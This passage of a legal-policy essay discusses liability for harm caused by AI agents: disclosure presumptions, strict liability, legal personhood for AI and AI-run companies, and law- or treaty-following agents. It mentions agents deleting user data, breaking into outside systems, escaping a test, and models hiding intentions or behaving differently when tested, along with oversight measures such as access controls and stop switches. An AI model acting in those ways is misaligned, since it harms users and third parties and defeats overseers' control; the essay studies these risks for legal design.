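The Product Liability Directive goes further by letting a court order the company to disclose the evidence it holds, if claimants present enough evidence to make their claim plausible. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, claimants need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company may then try to prove the opposite.

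The withdrawn AI Liability Directive contained similar tools for fault-based claims, which both businesses and individuals could have used. They would have given the supplier limited help, because the duty to disclose covered only high-risk systems, which probably excludes a purchasing agent. The main presumption was that the defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did, so the supplier would still have had to prove the fault. For a system that was not high-risk, the court would also have had to find the causal link excessively difficult to prove before applying the presumption. In an interview with Jahangir about the withdrawal, Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the difficulty of assigning responsibility along a chain of AI companies, which the proposal had hardly addressed.

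A wider rule could apply to any AI agent and to every company in the chain:

> A person who shows that an AI agent probably caused a loss may require the companies that developed, deployed or used the agent to disclose the relevant records. If a company withholds the records, has deleted them, or never kept them despite a duty to do so, the court must presume the facts the records could have shown, unless the company disproves them.

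The presumption also fixes a defect in the control clause by attaching a consequence to the duty to keep logs. Without it, a company that kept no log could argue that it owed nothing, because a log would not have stopped the intrusion.

It is also useful across borders. A court in State D may be unable to force a deployer in State B to hand over its logs, but it can draw a conclusion from their absence without anyone's help. The supplier would still need a country that would enforce the judgment.

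The drawback is that companies may have to reveal trade secrets or customers' data, or pay to settle weak claims because disclosure is expensive. A court can limit the first problem by restricting who sees the records. The word "probably" limits the second, although a victim who cannot identify the agent will not meet that standard. Only a fund that pays without a defendant can properly compensate such victims.

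### Matching the clause to the harm

The clauses can work together. For instance, a stranger could claim from the deployer under strict liability, and the deployer could then use the control clause to recover from a developer that breached one of its duties. The stranger would be paid first, and the companies, which hold the evidence, would argue about its meaning afterwards.

| Harm | Most suitable clause | What the drafter should add |
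|---|---|---|
| The agent places a wrong order or accepts bad terms | Attribution to the user | A rule on orders the other side should have questioned, and a chance for consumers to correct errors |
| The agent deletes its own user's business data, as at PocketOS | Duties by control | Disclosure of logs, since the user may have chosen some of the permissions |
| The agent injures someone or erases a family's data | Strict liability for a defective product | Presumptions where the technology is too complex for the victim to prove a defect |
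| The agent breaks into a stranger's system, as in the purchasing case | Strict liability of the deployer | Compulsory insurance, and recovery from a developer that contributed |
| An agent under test escapes, as at Hugging Face | Strict liability that covers testing | A duty to monitor the test and keep records of alerts |
| One failure harms thousands of businesses in several countries | Channelling with insurance and a fund | A register, a rule for unregistered agents and recognition of judgments abroad |

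## Giving AI systems legal status or legal duties

Under all of these clauses, a person or an ordinary company pays for the harm. Some lawyers would allow victims to sue the AI agent itself, or a company that the agent runs. Others would impose legal duties on agents without making them legal persons. Both proposals stop treating AI as a tool, because a tool cannot have legal obligations. In practice, each works only if the victim has someone solvent to claim against.

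### What it would take to sue an AI system

No AI system is yet a legal person, according to Blycha and colleagues. A State that wanted to create one would need a register, so that a court could tell one defendant from another. Because a company can start a thousand copies of an agent, the law would have to specify whether they are one legal person or a thousand. The agent would also need paid-in capital or an insurance policy, and somebody would have to receive court papers, hand over records and instruct a lawyer on its behalf.

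Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a law article on the non-human legal persons of the past two thousand years, which include Roman associations, companies, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers. All of them acted through human officeholders whom the law could "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". An AI agent acts by itself, sometimes with no human officeholder. The law article concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the main issue is enforcement.

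Blycha and colleagues point out that under Australian company law, a company's "officers" include anyone who takes part in its decisions or can significantly affect its finances. A similar rule could treat whoever can change an AI agent's permissions as its officer, even if the register names somebody else.

In the purchasing case, suppose State B lets the deployer register its agent as a legal person. The agent would be liable without fault, and the deployer could lose only what it puts into the agent. On the earlier figures, blocking outside logins costs 50,000 euros and reduces the chance of the 2 million euro loss from 10% to 4%.

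| Money behind the agent | What the supplier recovers | What the block saves the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| €10,000 of capital | €10,000 | €600 |
| €300,000 of capital | €300,000 | €18,000 |
| €1 million of capital | €1 million | €60,000 |
| €2 million of insurance, priced by risk | €2 million | €120,000 |

As with a small deployer, the block is worth its cost only if the agent's capital is above about 833,000 euros, and a deployer that could choose that capital would probably choose much less. With full insurance, the supplier does as well as it would if the deployer were strictly liable and insured. The insurance pays the supplier, and a legislature can require it without creating a new legal person.

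Krook considers holding AI agents themselves responsible for crimes, but finds the idea unsatisfying in practice. A fine, for example, would fall on whoever supplied the agent's money.

### The European Parliament's "electronic persons"

The best-known official proposal came from the European Parliament in February 2017. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2023) recounts that the Parliament's legal affairs committee called civil liability for robots "a crucial issue". The full Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, as a long-term option, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. It also listed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund as options.

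In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against making robots "electronic persons". They argued that the Parliament had overrated what robots could do and that victims could prove liability under existing law. Their argument about robots' abilities is much weaker today. Their argument about proof was too optimistic, but presumptions and disclosure duties can ease the victim's burden without creating a new legal person. The Commission did not take up the idea of electronic persons. In October 2020 the Parliament itself adopted a resolution that said AI systems did not need legal personality and proposed strict liability for their operators.

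Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the best-known academic case against legal personhood for AI systems in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They accepted that a legislature could make an AI system a legal person. But they objected that people would use the system to shield themselves from liability, and that it could not be held to account in any way that helped its victims. A maker could transfer a risky activity to the AI system, keep the profits and leave the system with too little money to pay a judgment.

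States have done something similar. They set up the International Tin Council, which had its own legal personality, to steady the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing banks and metal traders hundreds of millions of pounds. In 1989 Britain's highest court held that the member States were not liable for these debts, and the creditors later settled for part of the money. The Council had human officials and wealthy members, and its creditors had chosen to deal with it. The supplier in the purchasing case would have none of these advantages against an underfunded agent.

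This objection is convincing if legal personality for an AI agent limits its makers' liability. It is weaker if the victim can claim from both the agent's assets and the companies behind it, because the agent is then an additional defendant. But the makers then gain little from registering the agent, and the legislature has to explain what purpose the extra legal person serves.

### Companies owned by people and run by AI

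The best current argument for giving AI systems legal status is that it identifies the defendant. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would create and own but AI systems would run. Many models, copies and subordinate agents could work for one A-corp, and a victim could sue it without finding out which of them caused the loss. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) compares this with the ordinary corporation, which gave victims of large enterprises a registered name to sue and identifiable assets to claim against.

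The proposal is meant to link what AI systems do to particular human owners, and to give the law a stable unit to deal with when the software behind it keeps changing. *How to Count AIs* avoids the philosophical question of which pieces of software make up a single agent, and relies instead on incentives and selection among A-corps.

Other supporters also argue for legal status without claiming that AI is conscious. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) summarises several of their views. Researchers at Google DeepMind describe personhood as a "flexible bundle of obligations" that lawmakers could vary with the context. Novelli defends a limited status as a way to distribute liability in complicated systems, and Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents could sue and be sued in their own names.

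*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) objects that a company is a group of people, whose decisions courts can trace to individuals, and that company law struggles with owners who take risks behind limited liability. It also notes that software already makes trades and negotiates contracts for people without being a legal person. The last point is fair, but it does not solve the problem of identification, because a seller can know that an agent acts for somebody and still be unable to find out for whom.

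Like attribution to the user, an A-corp would suit contracts better than accidents, because an accident victim cannot check its funds or ask its owners for a guarantee beforehand. If the supplier could trace the intrusion to the A-corp, the registered name would help, but the amount recovered would depend on the A-corp's assets, its insurance and any right to claim the rest from its owners. Drafters who favor A-corps should settle those matters first.

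### Argentina's bill and the older American route

On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. The bill would replace a 1972 companies law. Muñoz (2026) reported in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* that the deregulation minister defended the bill before a Senate committee in June, and that the bill raised concerns about responsibility, state control, money laundering and jobs. Bianchi (2026) reported in *Avanza la ley de empresas sin empleados en Argentina* that the government was still promoting the bill on 31 July.

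*One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI* (Pearson, 2026) describes human shareholders as optional under Argentina's plan. If that is right, the plan differs from the A-corp on the point that matters most to a victim, because the company might have no owner behind it. President Javier Milei has argued that limited liability "is a precondition for their existence" if AI systems make independent decisions. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that an AI chief executive facing bankruptcy would presumably do anything to avoid it. That danger exists only if the agent would act to protect its company's money. If it would not, the threat of a judgment would not make it careful either, and a victim could collect only what the company had in the bank.

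In the United States, giving an AI system legal status may not require a new law. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that anyone can in effect give an algorithm legal personality by putting it in control of a limited liability company. The founder writes an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the algorithm determines, and then leaves the company. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepted that this was possible and warned that such companies could operate beyond the effective reach of regulators. This form of legal status is the worst for victims, because the founder has gone and nobody had to leave money in the company to compensate them.

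### What a State would be departing from

Argentina was a member of UNESCO when the organisation adopted its 2021 recommendation, under which States should take into account that AI systems should not be given legal personality. Its government could reply that the company is the legal person and the AI agent only runs it. That reply is weaker against paragraph 35, which reserves responsibility for people and "existing legal entities", because an automated company would be a new kind of entity. Allowing such companies would not break a legal obligation, but Argentina would be departing from a position it adopted with the other member States.

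The UNESCO text does not prevent the American route. A limited liability company is an existing legal entity, so ultimate responsibility still rests with a legal person, as paragraph 68 requires, even if the company has almost no money. A revised paragraph would protect victims better if it required the responsible person to be able to pay compensation.

One State's choice also affects the others. Courts usually recognise a company that was validly formed abroad, so the deployer in State B could register its agents wherever the capital requirement was lowest. State D could protect its residents by refusing to apply foreign limits on liability when an AI-run company causes harm on its territory. It could also require a guarantee from the company's owners or whoever supplies its computing power. The Council of Europe convention does not prohibit AI-run companies, but a Party that allowed them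 to operate without funds would struggle to show that it had ensured accountability.

### Duties without rights

A more modest proposal would give AI agents duties but no rights. Small children are in roughly the reverse position, with rights but few duties. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls an entity a "legal actor" if the law treats its acts as its own and imposes duties on it. The paper proposes requiring developers and deployers, at least in high-stakes uses such as government, to design agents that refuse illegal instructions. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would harm their principal too much.

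O'Keefe and colleagues would have AI agents follow the most important laws, such as the core of criminal and constitutional law, but would not require perfect obedience to every law. An agent could take some legal risk where the law was unclear. Their case is strongest for government because legal immunities often prevent victims from suing officials or the State afterwards. They suggest that anyone who wants to deploy an agent there should first have to show that it follows the law.

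*Law-Following AI* also answers the objection that a tool cannot have duties. People blame the stabber and not the knife, but the paper argues that if a knife could detect that it was about to be used for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. However, a legislature could achieve the same result by requiring manufacturers to build knives that way, much as it requires carmakers to fit brakes, without deciding that the knife owes anyone a duty.

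A duty on the agent is more useful as a standard for judging what the agent did. Many crimes and civil wrongs depend on intention or knowledge, which a court may hesitate to attribute to software. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest inferring intention or knowledge from the agent's instructions, training and recorded reasoning. Alternatively, a court could ask whether a reasonable person with the same information would have expected the harm. The strict liability clause for deployers needs such a test because it includes the word "knowingly".

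Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks for a precedent in Spanish entities that lack legal personality. Under Spanish tax law, for instance, an unsettled estate or jointly owned property can owe tax. This shows that the law can impose duties without granting personality. But the tax office can collect from the estate's assets or pursue the people who share in it, and an AI agent with duties and no property has neither assets nor people who share in them.

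O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal to place legal duties on AI agents would mainly offer the supplier fewer intrusions. It would not give the supplier anyone new to sue. They say that they do not want to deflect accountability from developers and users, and they discuss compensation claims and fines, but the supplier would still need a separate rule making a solvent company pay when its agent broke the law.

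### How a treaty-following agent would work

Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi apply the idea to States in *Treaty-Following AI*. Two or more States would agree on a treaty and deploy AI agents that follow their instructions unless doing so would breach the treaty. The treaty would limit the agents' goals and methods, like the written principles AI companies already use in training. The agents would not be legal persons, or even legal actors with duties of their own.

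Suppose that, before the embassy intrusion described earlier, States A and D had agreed that their agents would not enter each other's diplomatic systems without authorisation. Having found the leaked password, the trade ministry's agent would go through these steps before logging in:

1. It notices that the login may raise a problem under the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant article and considers what it could mean, for instance whether holding a working password counts as authorisation.
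3. If the article is unclear, it consults other sources, such as rulings by a tribunal that the treaty set up.
4. It estimates how likely the login is to be a breach, and compares the result with the level of legal risk that the treaty allows.
5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and looks for a lawful alternative, such as public documents.

Maas and Olasunkanmi want to make it easier for states to trust each other's promises about AI agents. If an agent working for State A breaks into an embassy, State D cannot tell whether an official ordered the break-in or the agent chose it as a convenient method, and may assume the worst. A human official who received such an order might refuse or leak it, but they cite experiments in which AI agents complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did. If agents were built to refuse such actions, State A could make a more credible promise,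 with fewer intrusive inspections.

### Reading the treaty, and getting it wrong

By default, the agent would interpret the treaty under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). It would read the words in good faith, giving them their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. It would also consider later agreements between the parties, their practice in applying the treaty and other relevant rules of international law. If the meaning were still unclear, it could consult the records of the negotiations.

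Some of these sources are hard to obtain or easy to fake. According to *Treaty-Following AI*, the negotiating records of nearly all Council of Europe treaties are inaccessible. A government could also flood the internet with false accounts of how States apply a treaty to influence what other States' AI agents conclude. Maas and Olasunkanmi recommend authenticated records, precise definitions in the treaty and a tribunal that could rule on hypothetical cases before an agent met them. They expect some disagreement to remain, since each State will want its agents to choose the defensible reading that favours it.

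The agent's reading of the treaty would serve as an internal compliance check, like advice from a ministry's own lawyer, and would not bind anyone else, including State D or a court. If the agent wrongly concluded that the password counted as authorisation, the login would still breach the treaty. State A would be responsible, because the conduct of a ministry's own agent is attributable to the State and an honest mistake about the law is not normally an excuse.

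Maas and Olasunkanmi recommend that the treaty state this attribution expressly. One reason is that an agent skilled in legal argument might otherwise conclude that the treaty does not bind it, because it is neither a party nor an organ of a State party. They reject international legal personality for agents because it would separate the agent from the State whose promise it is supposed to keep.

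State D would therefore have a State as defendant, which can almost always pay but is hard to force to pay. A private victim would depend on its government to bring the claim. The proposal mainly concerns agents that States deploy, so it would not normally cover the purchasing agent. Maas and Olasunkanmi mention, however, that a treaty could make each party responsible for breaches by any agent operating from its territory. State D could then claim the supplier's 2 million euros from State B without proving that State B had been careless. States with large AI industries would be reluctant to accept the proposal, probably because few others would give victims a defendant so able to pay.

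### Whether a model's reasoning is a safeguard

Osmond and Jego object that this kind of legal reasoning is "merely advanced prompt engineering". A language model produces likely text, and the proposal depends on that text being a refusal. They argue that only access controls and closed environments determine what an agent can do. If the ministry's software cannot connect to the embassy's server, it does not matter what the model concludes about the password.

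Maas and Olasunkanmi had already conceded part of this criticism in their article, published three months earlier. They describe tests in which models correctly explained how to identify a rule of customary law but had actually run a general literature search that relied on unsuitable sources. They also report that training a model not to express bad intentions can teach it to hide them. Greater legal skill may not help, because it can also make a model's excuses more convincing.

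They answer that States may not need to know how an agent reasons. The parties could test the agents on many cases until they were satisfied with the agents' conclusions, much as people assess a human judge by the consistency of the judge's rulings without being able to read the judge's mind. They also discuss outside controls, including switches that stop an agent during a run and a certified server that checks its decisions.

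The comparison with judges is only partly reassuring, because models may recognise a test and behave differently during it. The parties would also have to verify that the agent in use was the one they had tested, and that no government was running an unrestricted agent in a hidden data centre. In a group of agents, each could conclude that its own step was lawful even though the whole operation was not.

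Osmond and Jego are right about acts that a drafter can specify in advance, such as connecting to an embassy's server, because a block is more reliable than the agent's legal reasoning. But access controls cannot settle questions such as whether a shipment of equipment is for peaceful use, which depend on facts and judgement that no list of permissions contains. In those cases, the agent's legal reasoning could stop some breaches, with an official making the final decision where a mistake would be serious. The treaty should make the State responsible whether the agent's reasoning, the official or the block failed, so that the victim does not have to find out which.
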